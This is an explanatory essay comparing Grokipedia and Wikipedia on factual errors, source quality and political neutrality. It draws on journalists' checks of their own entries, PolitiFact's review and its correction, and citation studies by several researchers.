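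## Which encyclopedia makes more factual errors?

Grokipedia probably makes more factual errors than Wikipedia in the articles that Grok has rewritten, but nobody appears to have measured the difference properly. Most of the evidence is individual mistakes that journalists, academics and the subjects of biographies have noticed. These examples show the kinds of errors Grokipedia makes, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it makes them, which is what Musk's claim about accuracy depends on.

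### How the errors get in

People often call any false statement by a language model a hallucination. Mike Caulfield, who teaches people to check online claims, argues in *We're not taking the fact-checking powers of AI seriously enough* that this habit makes people worse at finding the truth, because they stop asking where the mistake came from. He calls something a hallucination only after ruling out other explanations. In his experience, most errors by AI that can search the web come from combining search results badly or trusting the wrong ones.

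Some of Grokipedia's errors seem to be inventions. Charlie Savage, a *New York Times* reporter, looked up his entry in January 2026, when version 0.2 was online. *Grokipedia's Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)* (Savage, 2026) describes the result. The entry said he had published an article on 30 July 2020 about Kevin Clinesmith, a former FBI lawyer, and that a *National Review* writer had then published one accusing him of quoting selectively from Clinesmith's plea agreement. Neither article existed, and there was no agreement to quote from because Clinesmith did not plead guilty until 19 August. In the real dispute, Savage had criticised the *National Review* writer, who conceded the main point, and Grokipedia's footnote linked to that concession.

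Savage thinks Grok's instructions push it to find conservative criticism of its subjects, and that it makes some up when it can't find enough. His own entry fits this explanation, since the basic facts of his life were accurate and more detailed than Wikipedia's. But xAI has not published the instructions, so his explanation remains a guess. Savage (2026) recounts in *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* that Grok at first refused to correct the entry and later removed most of the inventions.

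Bill Adair's second page, in version 0.3, confused him with Marion Danne "Bill" Adair, a baseball coach who died in 2002. The page, labeled "fact-checked by Grok", described him as having spent 19 years in minor league baseball and briefly managed the Chicago White Sox in 1970 before founding PolitiFact and becoming a professor at Duke University. Much of this was true of one man or the other, but PolitiFact opened in 2007, five years after the coach's death, so comparing a few dates would have exposed the mistake.

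Grok also repeats other people's false statements. Sanger wrote that several inaccuracies in his version 0.1 entry came from bad sources. At one point the entry implied that he had opposed unrestricted open editing, the model he had brought to Wikipedia. Some journalists had said the same thing about him, and Grok apparently repeated it.

Renée DiResta's entry in version 0.1 falsely stated that her team at the Stanford Internet Observatory had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. According to DiResta, who studies online misinformation, in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, the claim came from Mike Benz, a former State Department official, and the writer Michael Shellenberger repeated it in 68 pages of written testimony to Congress. Grok copied it from that testimony. A congressional record looks authoritative, but it includes whatever witnesses choose to submit. Shellenberger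 also complained in the testimony about the treatment of a news story on Hunter Biden's laptop. Grok combined the two subjects and wrote that DiResta's team had been involved in Twitter's handling of that story, an allegation that even Shellenberger's testimony did not include.

The historian Richard Evans, a specialist in Nazi Germany, tested version 0.1 for *The Guardian* and found something similar in its article on Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and later his minister for war production. Dezső reports in *Elon Musk's latest move* that the article repeated distortions Speer had spread about himself, although an award-winning biography had corrected them in 2017. Evans thought Grok was giving chatroom comments the same standing as serious scholarship. A model that gives every source the same weight will often repeat Speer's version, because it had decades to spread before the biography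 appeared.

Sometimes a citation does not support a statement that may still be true. Version 0.1's article on the Canadian singer Feist copied Wikipedia's text but added that her father had died in May 2021. Tuquero followed the citation to a 2017 ranking of Canadian indie rock songs, which did not mention her father's death, since he was still alive then. The source therefore does not support the sentence, but that doesn't prove the sentence is false, and Tuquero does not say that it is.

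Finally, a statement can become false after it is written. Steven Pruitt has made more edits to English Wikipedia than anyone else. In late 2025, his Grokipedia entry listed his employer as a company he had left more than a year earlier. In *Nine Based Takes on Grokipedia*, Harrison traced the error to Pruitt's LinkedIn profile, which still named the old job. Wikipedia's article on Pruitt did not have this error or several others he noticed.

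Outdated facts became more common in version 0.2 after Grokipedia's updates stopped in April 2026. *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April* (Techdirt, 2026) quotes DiResta and Robertson, who found that even the article on SpaceX, by then xAI's parent company, did not mention that it had gone public on 12 June. Updates resumed in the autumn. The blogger Camestros Felapton (2026) noticed in *Slopopedia lurches back* that Grokipedia had recorded some recent deaths and no longer described Andy Burnham as mayor of Greater Manchester, since he had become prime minister. But many errors remained on less prominent pages.

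Wikipedia gets out of date too. *A Comparative Quality Assessment of AI-Generated and Community-Edited Encyclopedic Content* (Orban, 2025) found that Wikipedia's robotics article relied on car-industry statistics from 2016 and its blockchain article on data from 2022. An old statistic is not an error if the article says which year it is from. Still, volunteers have to notice old figures and find new ones, and AI ought to be good at keeping thousands of figures current.

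### PolitiFact's review, and its own mistake

On 12 November 2025, PolitiFact published Tuquero's article, one of the best-known checks of version 0.1. PolitiFact says it looked at articles on "various topics including science, music and economics", but doesn't say how many it read or how it picked them. It concluded that where Grokipedia's text differed from Wikipedia's, the new material lacked references, had references that did not support it, or introduced misleading or opinionated claims.

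One of PolitiFact's examples came from the article on the Nobel Prize in Physics. Grok had added the claim that physics is traditionally the first award presented at the Nobel ceremony. PolitiFact said this appeared to be wrong, because the prize for medicine had come first in recent years.

Grokipedia was right. The Nobel committees announce the medicine prize first, in October, but the physics prize is presented first at the ceremony in December. Caulfield discovered this while looking for an example of an AI error to show students. He checked the claim with Claude, Anthropic's language model, using a long set of research instructions he had written for it, and was surprised when its answer supported Grokipedia. He then checked the programme for the 2024 ceremony and watched a video of the prizes being presented. PolitiFact confirmed the order with the Nobel Foundation, removed the example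 and added a correction on 5 December.

By then Harrison, a journalist who covers Wikipedia, had repeated the mistake. He suggested that Grok might have inferred from the physics prize's greater press coverage that it came first. The explanation was plausible, but Grok had not made the error, and Harrison later corrected his article as well.

PolitiFact's correction removed the Nobel sentence, its clearest example of a false statement about the world. The remaining examples are mostly about references: Grokipedia cited the wrong chapter of a book by the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, used Instagram videos as sources for an article about an Adele song, and left out Wikipedia's references for "Monday". These are real faults, and readers have good reason to distrust a statement they can't check. But the corrected review is better evidence that Grokipedia 0.1 had poor citations than that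 it had more false statements than Wikipedia.

PolitiFact was also right that the Nobel sentence had no citation. A link to the ceremony's programme might have prevented the confusion. When Caulfield looked for the sentence in Grokipedia, it was gone, and he could find no record of its removal.

### When people check their own entries

Adair, Sanger, Savage and DiResta had an advantage over PolitiFact because each knew the subject extremely well. An outside fact-checker would have struggled to check Grokipedia's claim that Sanger's family was only nominally religious, but Sanger could say at once that it was nonsense. He also knew that he had not become a Christian out of enthusiasm for intelligent design, and that his father's work on seabirds had not made him an agnostic.

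Most of the mistakes Sanger found were minor, such as misplaced emphasis, overgeneralisations, and associations between facts that would sound reasonable to a stranger. He thought the entry was fairly typical of those he had read. Harrison reports that Musk responded that Sanger should "calm down" because the site was still at version 0.1. That is a reasonable defence of a draft, but it is odd given Musk's claim that this version was already better than Wikipedia.

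The weakness of these checks is that people also care how an encyclopedia portrays them. Adair's height and the date of Clinesmith's plea are matters of record, but whether Sanger found it a "challenge" to work with people who lacked expertise is partly a judgement about his past, which he might remember differently from his former colleagues. Political sympathy does not explain all the complaints, however. Savage works for a newspaper that Musk regards as a source of propaganda, while Sanger shares much of Musk's view of Wikipedia, and both found fabricated claims.

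Specialists checking other articles have had mixed results. *Analyzing the Mistakes in Grokipedia's Entry for Alliterative Verse* (2025), by an enthusiast for modern alliterative poetry whose work Grokipedia's entry often cites, found no outright inventions and called the entry surprisingly accurate, "but also dangerously almost accurate". The Cornell Review's *Musk Launches Grokipedia, an AI-written Encyclopedia* found at least ten errors in the article about Cornell University. That count is hard to interpret without knowing how many errors the same reader would have found in Wikipedia's article.

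### Thirty-two errors against none

Adair checked both encyclopedias and found 32 errors in the 5,600-word Grokipedia page that was really about him, and none in Wikipedia's 700-word article. Only seven of the 32 were details that Grok seemed to have made up, such as an award from Manhattan College.

Grokipedia's error rate in this article was 32 ÷ 5.6, or about 5.7 per 1,000 words. Wikipedia's observed rate was zero, but a short article can be free of errors partly by luck. Suppose that errors fall at random through an encyclopedia's text at a rate of *r* per 1,000 words. A 700-word article will then have 0.7*r* errors on average, and the probability that it has none is

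e^(−0.7*r*)

where e is about 2.718. This probability falls to 5% when 0.7*r* is about 3, which makes *r* about 3 ÷ 0.7, or 4.3. A clean article of 700 words is therefore compatible, by the usual 5% standard, with any underlying rate up to about 4.3 errors per 1,000 words. That is a lot of errors, and not very far below 5.7.

A direct comparison is less favorable to Grokipedia. All 32 errors were in its article, which has 5,600 of the two articles' combined 6,300 words, or eight-ninths. If both articles had the same true error rate per word, each error would have an eight-ninths chance of being in Grokipedia's, and the chance of all 32 being there would be (8/9)³², or about 2.3%. On these assumptions, luck is a poor explanation for the gap.

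But errors don't occur at random, because a writer who misunderstands something may get it wrong every time it comes up. Grokipedia's article was also extremely repetitive. Adair doesn't say how many of his 32 errors were repeats. If they came from only eight separate misunderstandings, the chance that all eight would be in the longer article is (8/9)⁸, or about 39%, so that result wouldn't be unusual.

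Adair's comparison provides fairly good evidence that Grokipedia's article on him was worse than Wikipedia's. It provides very little evidence about other articles, because it covers only one article from each site, however thorough the check. Adair is also an atypical subject, since he shares a name with another public figure and has spent much of his career finding other people's mistakes.

The comparison also depends on how one counts errors. Someone who reads each article in full will find 32 errors on Grokipedia and none on Wikipedia, but the rate per 1,000 words matters more to someone looking for a single fact, as does whether the fact is there at all. An encyclopedia can avoid errors by leaving information out. *Wikipedia: A Key Tool for Global Public Health Promotion* describes an early study in which Wikipedia answered only 40% of a set of questions about drugs, while a professional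 reference site answered 82.5%. Wikipedia's drug articles had few factual errors but often lacked important information.

### Why chosen articles mislead

Suppose 1,000 people look themselves up in both encyclopedias, and 5% of the entries on each site, or about 50, contain a serious error. Few editors in late 2025 would want to publish a story about the Wikipedia errors, because that story is old, but the Grokipedia errors make a new story about a famous billionaire. Readers could easily see dozens of complaints about Grokipedia and almost none about Wikipedia, even though the error rates were identical.

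Journalists also tend to check controversial subjects, where they expect problems and where Grok rewrote nearly every article in version 0.1. Their findings will therefore overstate how often someone reading about a village or a football season encounters an error.

Admirers of Grokipedia also choose which articles to compare. Orban, an independent researcher, compared version 0.1 with Wikipedia on seven subjects he knew well: Bitcoin, cryptocurrency, blockchain, robotics, entrepreneurship, SpaceX and Elon Musk. He rated each article from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. Grokipedia averaged 33.0 points out of 35 and Wikipedia 26.7, with most of the difference coming from newer data, more citations and greater depth. On accuracy, both sites scored 5 out of 5 for every article.

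Orban takes this perfect tie to validate AI-generated content in technical fields, but it is far too weak to support that conclusion. He was the only judge, and he doesn't mention hiding which site an article came from. He also didn't report an error count. Because all 14 articles got the highest possible mark, the scores cannot show which site has fewer mistakes. His result does suggest that the articles had no glaring errors, at least to someone who knew the subjects well, and it should be considered alongside the biographies.

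### What a fair test needs

The best-known test of this kind is the journal *Nature*'s 2005 comparison of Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Its journalists chose pairs of articles on scientific subjects and sent each pair to an expert without saying which article came from which encyclopedia. They received 42 usable reviews. The experts found eight serious errors, four in each encyclopedia. They also found 162 smaller factual errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in *Britannica*, or about 3.9 and 2.9 per article. Wikipedia was somewhat less accurate, but the gap was much smaller than many people had expected.

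*Britannica* attacked the study, complaining, among other things, that some reviewers had seen excerpts or texts assembled from several articles, and that some of the supposed errors were not errors. *Nature* stood by its results. PolitiFact's Nobel mistake suggests that in a new test, a second expert should check each alleged error before it counts.

*Nature* covered only science and did not draw its topics at random. The organisers of a Grokipedia test should choose topics at random from those both encyclopedias cover, and report results for adapted and rewritten articles separately. They should give reviewers plain text without the site's name or layout. Some reviewers might still recognise Grok's style, so the organisers should ask them to guess which encyclopedia each article came from and check whether they do better than chance.

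The results should include errors per article and per 1,000 words, because the articles differ in length. *Nature* avoided this problem by choosing articles of similar length, but doing that here would exclude many of the articles in which Grok added the most. Serious errors need a separate count, because falsely accusing someone of censoring 22 million tweets is worse than giving them the wrong academic title.

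Systematic tests of Wikipedia show that this is practical. *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia* (2014) checked the German Wikipedia's articles on 100 drugs from the medical curriculum against standard pharmacology textbooks. The information was 99.7% accurate and 83.8% complete, and the English edition gave similar results. These results don't show how accurate Wikipedia's articles on politicians are, but the researchers did not pick the drugs because they expected to find mistakes.

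No comparable blind test of Grokipedia by experts, on randomly chosen topics, appears to have been published by December 2026. The available evidence on Musk's accuracy claim is therefore partial, and most of it weighs against the claim. The evidence against it is strongest for rewritten articles about living people and political disputes.

A larger study tested a related product, Grok Deep Search, a version of Grok that searches the web and writes reports. In *Wiki Live Challenge*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked eleven AI research systems, including Grok Deep Search, to write articles on 100 subjects whose Wikipedia articles had recently become "Good Articles", meaning they had passed a review by Wikipedia's editors. In December 2025, 11.4% of Grok Deep Search's statements conflicted with the Wikipedia articles, and only one system did worse. About 5% of Grok Deep Search's statements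 contradicted the sources it cited for them.

Grokipedia might do better than this, because Grok started from Wikipedia's text instead of writing from scratch, and models have improved a great deal since December 2025. The 11.4% is also not an error rate, because Wang and colleagues had another language model look for the conflicts and assumed that Wikipedia was right in all of them, an assumption Musk disputes. The 5% figure is harder for Musk to dismiss, since it does not depend on trusting Wikipedia.

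## Which encyclopedia relies on better sources?

Triedman and Mantzarlis found almost twice as many citations in Grokipedia 0.1 as in the Wikipedia articles with the same titles. In Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites*, Mantzarlis's preview of their results, 2.6 million citations made up 6.0% of the total. That implies a total of about 43 million, or 49 per article, compared with roughly 25 on Wikipedia.

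Wikipedia had more references in the articles that its volunteers had edited most. Mohammadi and Yasseri compared 17,790 of these with their Grokipedia versions and found that Wikipedia averaged 35 references per 1,000 words and Grokipedia 20. Grokipedia's articles were longer but still had fewer references in total. Both results are probably right, because volunteers tend to reference busy articles heavily and neglected ones lightly, so Grok had more room to add references to the neglected ones. Even where Grok had kept nearly all of Wikipedia's text on the busy pages, Grokipedia had 21 references per 1,000 words, compared with 34 in the originals.

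Grok also seems to have spread its references evenly across the rewritten articles, with a standard deviation of 5 references per 1,000 words, compared with 33 for the same articles on Wikipedia. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Epistemic Substitution*, found that Grokipedia's articles gained about 21 citations for every extra 1,000 words. In a later version of the study, they call this pattern consistent with "a mechanical quota", though they can't tell whether xAI set one. A careful editor would probably cite more sources for a disputed death toll than for the plot of a film.

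### How Wikipedia's editors rate sources

Triedman and Mantzarlis first judged both encyclopedias' sources by Wikipedia's Perennial Sources list. The list covers only 880 domains (website addresses such as nytimes.com), because editors add a source only after arguing about it repeatedly. They label most of these sources "generally reliable", "no consensus", "generally unreliable" or "deprecated". Editors should normally avoid deprecated sources altogether. Wikipedia's software stops editors from linking to "blacklisted" sources, usually because people have spammed Wikipedia with links to them.

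Wikipedia's editors state at the top of *Reliable sources/Perennial sources* that the list is neither a policy nor a guideline, that consensus can change, and that context matters "tremendously". They also don't enforce the list strictly. About 22% of the Wikipedia articles in Triedman and Mantzarlis's comparison cited a generally unreliable source.

Politics is not supposed to affect the ratings. Tech Policy Press' *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again* illustrates this with unicorns. A publication that wishes unicorns were real and one that is glad they aren't can both be reliable, because both correctly report that unicorns don't exist. Editors should prefer either one to a publication that reports that unicorns are real, whatever that publication thinks of them.

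### What version 0.1 cited

By the standards of this list, Grokipedia 0.1 had clearly worse sources than Wikipedia:

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of generally reliable sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations of generally unreliable sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations of blacklisted sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles citing a blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Rewritten articles citing a blacklisted source | 0.9% | 11.7% |
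| Controversial articles citing a blacklisted source | 2.0% | 21.7% |
| Controversial articles citing a generally unreliable source | 53% | 85.5% |

The Wikipedia column covers the matching articles. Its two figures for controversial topics come from Mantzarlis's preview, which DiResta quotes. The 53% figure shows that Wikipedia's volunteers often ignore their own advice on sources when they write about the subjects they argue about most.

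Because Grokipedia's reference lists were longer, its typical article still cited a slightly larger number of reliable sources than Wikipedia's. An average Grokipedia article had 49 citations, including about 3.8 to generally reliable sources and 2.6 to generally unreliable ones, compared with about 3.2 and 0.7 on Wikipedia. But a reader who checks a single footnote is more likely to find an unreliable source on Grokipedia.

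The percentages in the table imply that more than nine in ten of the articles with a blacklisted source were rewritten ones, although rewritten articles made up 44% of the site. The articles adapted from Wikipedia's text mostly did not cite these sites. Grokipedia also had a lower share of high-quality sources and a higher share of low-quality ones than Wikipedia in its articles on members of the US Congress and the British Parliament.

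The best-known finding is that Grokipedia cited Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum, 42 times, while Wikipedia's matching articles never did. Grokipedia also cited the conspiracy website InfoWars 34 times. The Stormfront citations are about one in a million, so we can infer very little from them about the article a typical reader would open, but they do suggest that xAI had no effective filter on sources.

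Other doubtful sources were much more common. Grokipedia cited Ancient Origins, a site that critics accuse of promoting pseudoscience, 7,665 times and *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, 2,903 times. Wikipedia's matching articles cited each at most once.

### Why the gap is wider per article

Blacklisted sources were between two and four times as common among Grokipedia's citations as among Wikipedia's, but the share of articles with at least one was nine times as high. Longer reference lists explain much of the difference. If each of an article's *n* citations has a probability *p* of being blacklisted, independently of the others, the chance that none of them is blacklisted is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one is therefore

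1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For Wikipedia, *p* is 0.0004 and *n* is about 25, which gives 1.0%. For Grokipedia, *n* is about 49, but *p* is less certain. Triedman and Mantzarlis give the blacklisted share as 0.1%, but also as 275% higher than Wikipedia's 0.04%, which would make it 0.15%. The formula gives 4.8% for the lower value and 7.1% for the higher one, and the actual figure is 5.5%. With only 25 citations per article, Grokipedia's figure would have been between 2.5% and 3.7%, so having twice as many citations nearly doubled it.

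The formula is approximate. It predicts 1.0% for Wikipedia, but the real figure was 0.6%, probably because reference lists vary greatly in length and bad sources tend to appear together in the same articles.

Grokipedia's articles on controversial topics tend to be long, which may explain why so many of them cite a blacklisted source. An article with 250 references, each with a 0.1% chance of being blacklisted, has a 22% chance of including at least one, almost exactly the share Triedman and Mantzarlis found among these articles. Grok may therefore have been no less careful about sources on these subjects than on others. Wikipedia's figure is harder to explain by length, since its articles on these subjects are long too and only 2.0% of them cited a blacklisted source. Editors seem to check them more closely, and the software blocks most new links to blacklisted sources anyway.

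### Does the list favour Wikipedia?

Judging Wikipedia by its own list is partly circular. Volunteers who follow the list will score well on it even if the list is wrong, and xAI never agreed to follow it. Comparing the figures for blacklisted sources is especially unfair because only Wikipedia has software that enforces the blacklist.

Triedman and Mantzarlis therefore repeated the comparison with scores that Hause Lin and colleagues published in 2023. Lin's team combined several sets of expert ratings of news websites into one score for each domain, from 0 (least reliable) to 1 (most reliable). Wikipedia again did better, with 27.4% of its citations going to domains that scored 0.6 or higher, compared with 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Domains that scored 0.2 or lower received only 0.03% of Grokipedia's citations, or 12,522, but that share was three times Wikipedia's.

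Grokipedia's share of good sources was 22% lower than Wikipedia's by these scores and 39% lower by the Perennial Sources list. The two measures cover different domains, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the list somewhat overstates Wikipedia's lead and that most of the lead is real.

Lin's scores, like the Perennial Sources list, cover only a minority of the citations on either site. Grokipedia may have had a lower share of high-scoring domains partly because it cited more unrated websites, such as those of town councils, which would not make its sources worse. But this doesn't explain why it also had a higher share of low-scoring domains.

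Musk would probably also object to the experts, because people who rate news sites tend to be journalists, fact-checkers or academics, and he thinks journalism and academia share a bias. The scores are good evidence that Wikipedia's volunteers did not invent a standard that suited them, but much weaker evidence that the volunteers and the experts don't share a bias.

### The dispute over banned outlets

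Sacks was objecting to ratings like those on the Perennial Sources list when he called for an encyclopedia that took account of "all the banned sources". According to DiResta, Sanger argues that only partisan bias explains why Wikipedia's editors accept CNN and *The Washington Post* but avoid the right-wing outlets *The Federalist* and *The Epoch Times*. Sanger wants Wikipedia to abolish what he calls "source blacklists". Several Republican members of Congress have also attacked Wikipedia's rules on sources.

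The most persuasive version of this argument would apply even if *The Epoch Times* were less accurate than *The Washington Post*. An outlet with a poor record will sometimes be the only one to report a fact, and Wikipedia will leave that fact out if its editors refuse to cite the outlet. If most of the outlets they refuse to cite are conservative, the missing facts will tend to be ones that conservatives care about. Judging each claim on its merits would avoid this problem. Volunteers have little time to do that, but an AI might have enough.

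Dezső replies that Wikipedia's editors regularly cite right-wing publications that have strict fact-checking, and that they judge left-wing newspapers by the same principles. The list gives this some support. Editors rate *The Wall Street Journal*, which has a conservative opinion section, as generally reliable, and have deprecated the left-wing sites Occupy Democrats and The Grayzone. But a few examples can't prove that editors apply the principles evenly. Testing that would require comparing outlets' error rates with their ratings.

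DiResta makes a different point, that some people want the list changed because it blocks their false claims. If every major news organisation has rejected the idea that vaccines cause autism, an encyclopedia can treat it as credible only by relying on other sources. She is probably right about some of the list's critics, but that doesn't show that the list is right about any particular outlet. She is more convincing about the process. Wikipedia's editors argue about sources in public, under written rules, and anyone can join in. xAI has not disclosed how Grok chooses its sources, so a conservative who thinks Grok has misjudged an outlet has no ruling to appeal against.

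The best argument against Musk and Sacks's approach may be how it worked when xAI tried it. Musk said his team had trained Grok to examine arguments critically, which should help it pick out the true facts in a bad source. But Sanger, who wants a wider range of sources, attributed several errors in his own entry to bad sources. He thought Grok lacked the judgment to question those sources, especially where accounts conflicted.

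The article "Clinton body count", about a conspiracy theory that falsely links Bill and Hillary Clinton to a series of deaths, shows the same weakness. It could reasonably cite InfoWars, since readers may want to know who spread the theory, but it described the site's lists of deaths as drawing on "public records and witness accounts" without warning readers about the site's record. InfoWars's owner, Alex Jones, owes $1.4 billion to families of Sandy Hook victims after repeatedly calling the school shooting a hoax.

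Grokipedia mostly used the same sources as Wikipedia, despite what Sacks said about banned sources. The two sites shared 57 of their 100 most-cited domains, including *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and the BBC.

### Scholars, governments and social media

References can be compared by the kind of author or institution behind them, as well as by reliability ratings. On this measure, Triedman and Mantzarlis's results at first appear to favour Grokipedia. Nineteen of its 100 most-cited domains were academic, compared with two of Wikipedia's. Wikipedia had more mainstream news outlets, 40 to Grokipedia's 29.

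But counting domains is misleading for academic sources. *Grokipedia mockery, pt. 2*, a blog post by aionwikipedia, points out that Wikipedia's editors usually link to research papers through doi.org, which redirects readers to the publisher's page. Papers from thousands of journals then count as citations of a single domain. Where Grok linked directly to the publishers, the same papers would be spread over many domains.

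Mehdizadeh and Hilbert avoided this problem by classifying each cited work individually. They wrote a manual with eight categories of source and had a language model apply it to every citation. For example, an opinion column in *The New York Times* counted as opinion, even though the newspaper mostly publishes news. In the first version of their paper, from December 2025, they compared 72 pairs of heavily revised articles. Academic works made up 31.8% of Wikipedia's citations and 8.8% of Grokipedia's.

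For a revised version in October 2026, they and a third author, Faezeh Khazaee, compared 1,000 pairs collected in September, when version 0.2 was at the end of its run. The academic share was 26.7% on Wikipedia and 9.9% on Grokipedia. News made up 43.5% of Wikipedia's citations and 30.9% of Grokipedia's. Grokipedia had higher shares of all the other categories:

- government and official sources, 12.4% to Wikipedia's 8.2%
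- companies, 12.2% to 7.1%
- charities, campaign groups and think tanks, 11.8% to 4.3%
- encyclopedias and other reference works, 13.4% to 7.0%
- user-generated content, such as social media posts and personal blogs, 6.6% to 1.4%
- opinion and advocacy, 2.7% to 2.0%

The language model sometimes misclassified a source. When a second model checked a sample, the two agreed on 81.8% of the citations. Errors of that size could affect the small difference in opinion pieces, but they are unlikely to explain why the share of academic sources was almost three times as high on Wikipedia. The articles were also among the most heavily revised on Wikipedia, so volunteers may have been unusually strict about their sources. But the researchers found differences in the same direction in a separate set of articles that editors had chosen for their importance.

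The gap was widest for history and society, and smaller for science and technology. Among the 72 pairs in the first version, the articles on George Washington, Ulysses S. Grant and Joseph Stalin had some of the least similar mixes of sources, while the mixes for *Doctor Who* and the PlayStation 3 were almost identical. This pattern matches the subjects that Grok mostly rewrote in version 0.1.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert warn that their categories do not rank sources by reliability. A national statistics office is usually the best source for a country's population, and a company's annual report is a good source for its revenue. Academic papers can be wrong or fraudulent. DiResta found that Grokipedia's coverage of vaccines and autism prominently featured discredited figures whose papers journals had retracted. Still, historians have spent decades cross-checking sources about Washington and Stalin,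 and an article that largely omits their work in favour of official websites and think tanks will probably be worse.

Grokipedia's heavier use of blogs and social media has advantages as well as dangers. A writer in Prospect received an "extremely flattering" Grokipedia entry of nearly 5,000 words, almost five times as long as the one on Wikipedia. Grok seemed to prefer the writer's own blog to mainstream news, which Wikipedia discourages. A blog is often the fullest record of what someone thinks, but few people write about their failures on their own blogs.

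### Grok as its own source

Grok itself wrote some of Grokipedia's sources. Version 0.1 had 1,050 links to conversations that X users had with the Grok chatbot and then shared, and it cited Grok's X account 232 times.

One of these links was in the introduction to the article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former prime minister of Belgium. It supported a sentence about how a food-contamination scandal had affected public trust in Belgian institutions. The linked conversation began with a user asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Verhofstadt. Grok ended its answer by describing the material as "some solid, some speculative". Grokipedia repeated one of the claims without that warning.

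Triedman and Mantzarlis think this could become a new form of citogenesis, the webcomic *xkcd*'s term for how a false statement gains credibility by circulating. Originally, someone adds a falsehood to Wikipedia, a journalist copies it, and an editor then cites the journalist's article as proof. With Grok the loop is shorter, because models from the same family produce both the claim and its source. Strangers can also influence the encyclopedia by asking Grok leading questions.

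Later versions of Grokipedia introduced another kind of circular sourcing by citing Grokipedia itself. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found no such citations in 69 articles from November 2025, but 269 in 1,000 articles from September 2026. These appeared in only 29 articles, including those on Iran and Israel, and made up about 0.1% of the sample's citations. Grokipedia's sources otherwise changed little. In the 69 articles compared at both dates, academic works rose from 9.9% to 10.4% of citations, news fell by 3.6 percentage points, and references per 1,000 words hardly changed.

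### Do the citations support the text?

Citing a famous newspaper does not support a claim that the newspaper never reported. None of the large comparisons of sources tested whether the citations supported the text. Triedman and Mantzarlis leave this to future research, and Mehdizadeh and Hilbert did not check for it, or confirm that all the cited works existed.

The direct evidence comes from small checks. In one, PolitiFact found that Grok had added text with no citations or with citations that did not support it. Grok probably invents relatively few of its references. Mohammadi and Yasseri cite comparisons in which Grok was less likely than many other chatbots to make up sources, though its citations still often contained inaccuracies.

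*LLMpedia* (2026) reports a larger check of Grokipedia's statements, but against Wikipedia and the wider web rather than the articles' own footnotes. Wikipedia neither confirmed nor refuted 19.1% of the statements. This should not count against Grokipedia's references, because a statement missing from Wikipedia may still be well supported by a footnote. An encyclopedia that added context that Wikipedia lacked would have many such statements.

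A proper test would involve taking random sentences from both sites, opening the pages they cite, and recording whether each page supports the sentence, contradicts it or doesn't mention the subject. It would have to cover both sites because Wikipedia's references can also be wrong, as the volunteer who checked ISBNs found.

The closest thing to such a test is Wang and colleagues' study of Grok Deep Search, in which about 5% of statements contradicted their cited sources. Grokipedia's rate could be higher or lower, but at 5%, an article with 49 individually cited statements would include two or three that contradict their sources.

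## Which encyclopedia is more politically neutral?

Musk is probably right that Wikipedia leans somewhat to the left, at least on American politics. But when researchers had four language models rate the neutrality of articles on politicians, all four, including Grok, scored Grokipedia lower than Wikipedia. The Grokipedia articles came from version 0.2. There is less evidence on version 0.1, which Musk said was already better, and it is more mixed.

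### How far left does Wikipedia lean?

In 2012 Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu published a study of more than 20,000 Wikipedia articles on US politics. They counted phrases that Democrats in Congress tend to use, such as "estate tax", and phrases that Republicans prefer, such as "death tax" for the same tax. The Democratic phrases were more common. According to Kellogg Insight's *Is Wikipedia Biased?*, the slant shrank over time, mostly because Wikipedia added less biased articles. Revisions to existing articles contributed only slightly. This slightly weakens the case that open editing makes Wikipedia neutral, although Greenstein and Zhu found in 2018 that heavily revised articles were less biased.

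David Rozado's *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (2024), published by the Manhattan Institute, analysed the tone of newer articles using a different method. Rozado looked up 1,628 political names and terms in an October 2022 copy of Wikipedia. For each one he sampled up to 200 paragraphs and had a language model, GPT-3.5, label the mention as positive (1), neutral (0) or negative (−1). The labels were more positive on average for left-of-centre figures than for right-of-centre ones among US presidents, members of Congress, governors, Supreme Court justices and journalists, and among the leaders of Western countries. Rozado calls this tendency "mild to moderate". He found no such gap for American think tanks and a negligible one for British MPs.

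One innocent explanation is that conservatives say more negative things, which Wikipedia reports. Rozado tried to rule this out by telling the model to rate how the text treated the person. But *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (Bayer 2024), a review with the same title as his report, published in Wikipedia's community newspaper, points out that he didn't compare the model's labels with human ones. Bayer has an obvious interest in the question, but takes the report seriously and makes some good points. Most of Rozado's groups are American, so he was largely measuring an international encyclopedia by one country's idea of the centre. Individuals also varied a lot within parties. Among Western leaders, Tony Abbott had the most negative average and Scott Morrison tied for the most positive, though both led Australia's main conservative party.

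Bayer mainly objects that Rozado defines fairness as equal sentiment towards left and right. Wikipedia's neutral point of view (NPOV) rule instead requires articles to reflect reliable sources, which may be harsher about one politician than another. To show that Wikipedia broke its own rule, a researcher would have to compare its articles with those sources. Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for the Wikimedia Foundation, acknowledge in *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* that surprisingly little rigorous research on NPOV exists.

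The appeal to reliable sources depends on which sources are chosen. *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia* (Yang and Colavizza, 2022) scored the news outlets that Wikipedia cited in 2020 by the politics of their Facebook followers, from −2 for a very liberal audience to +2 for a very conservative one. Wikipedia's average was −0.51, about the score of an outlet whose followers are half liberal and half moderate. The lean remained after the paper adjusted for the outlets' factual reliability, so it is hard to attribute the whole lean to liberal outlets being more accurate. But an outlet's audience is only a rough guide to its reporting, and only about a sixth of Wikipedia's citations had a score.

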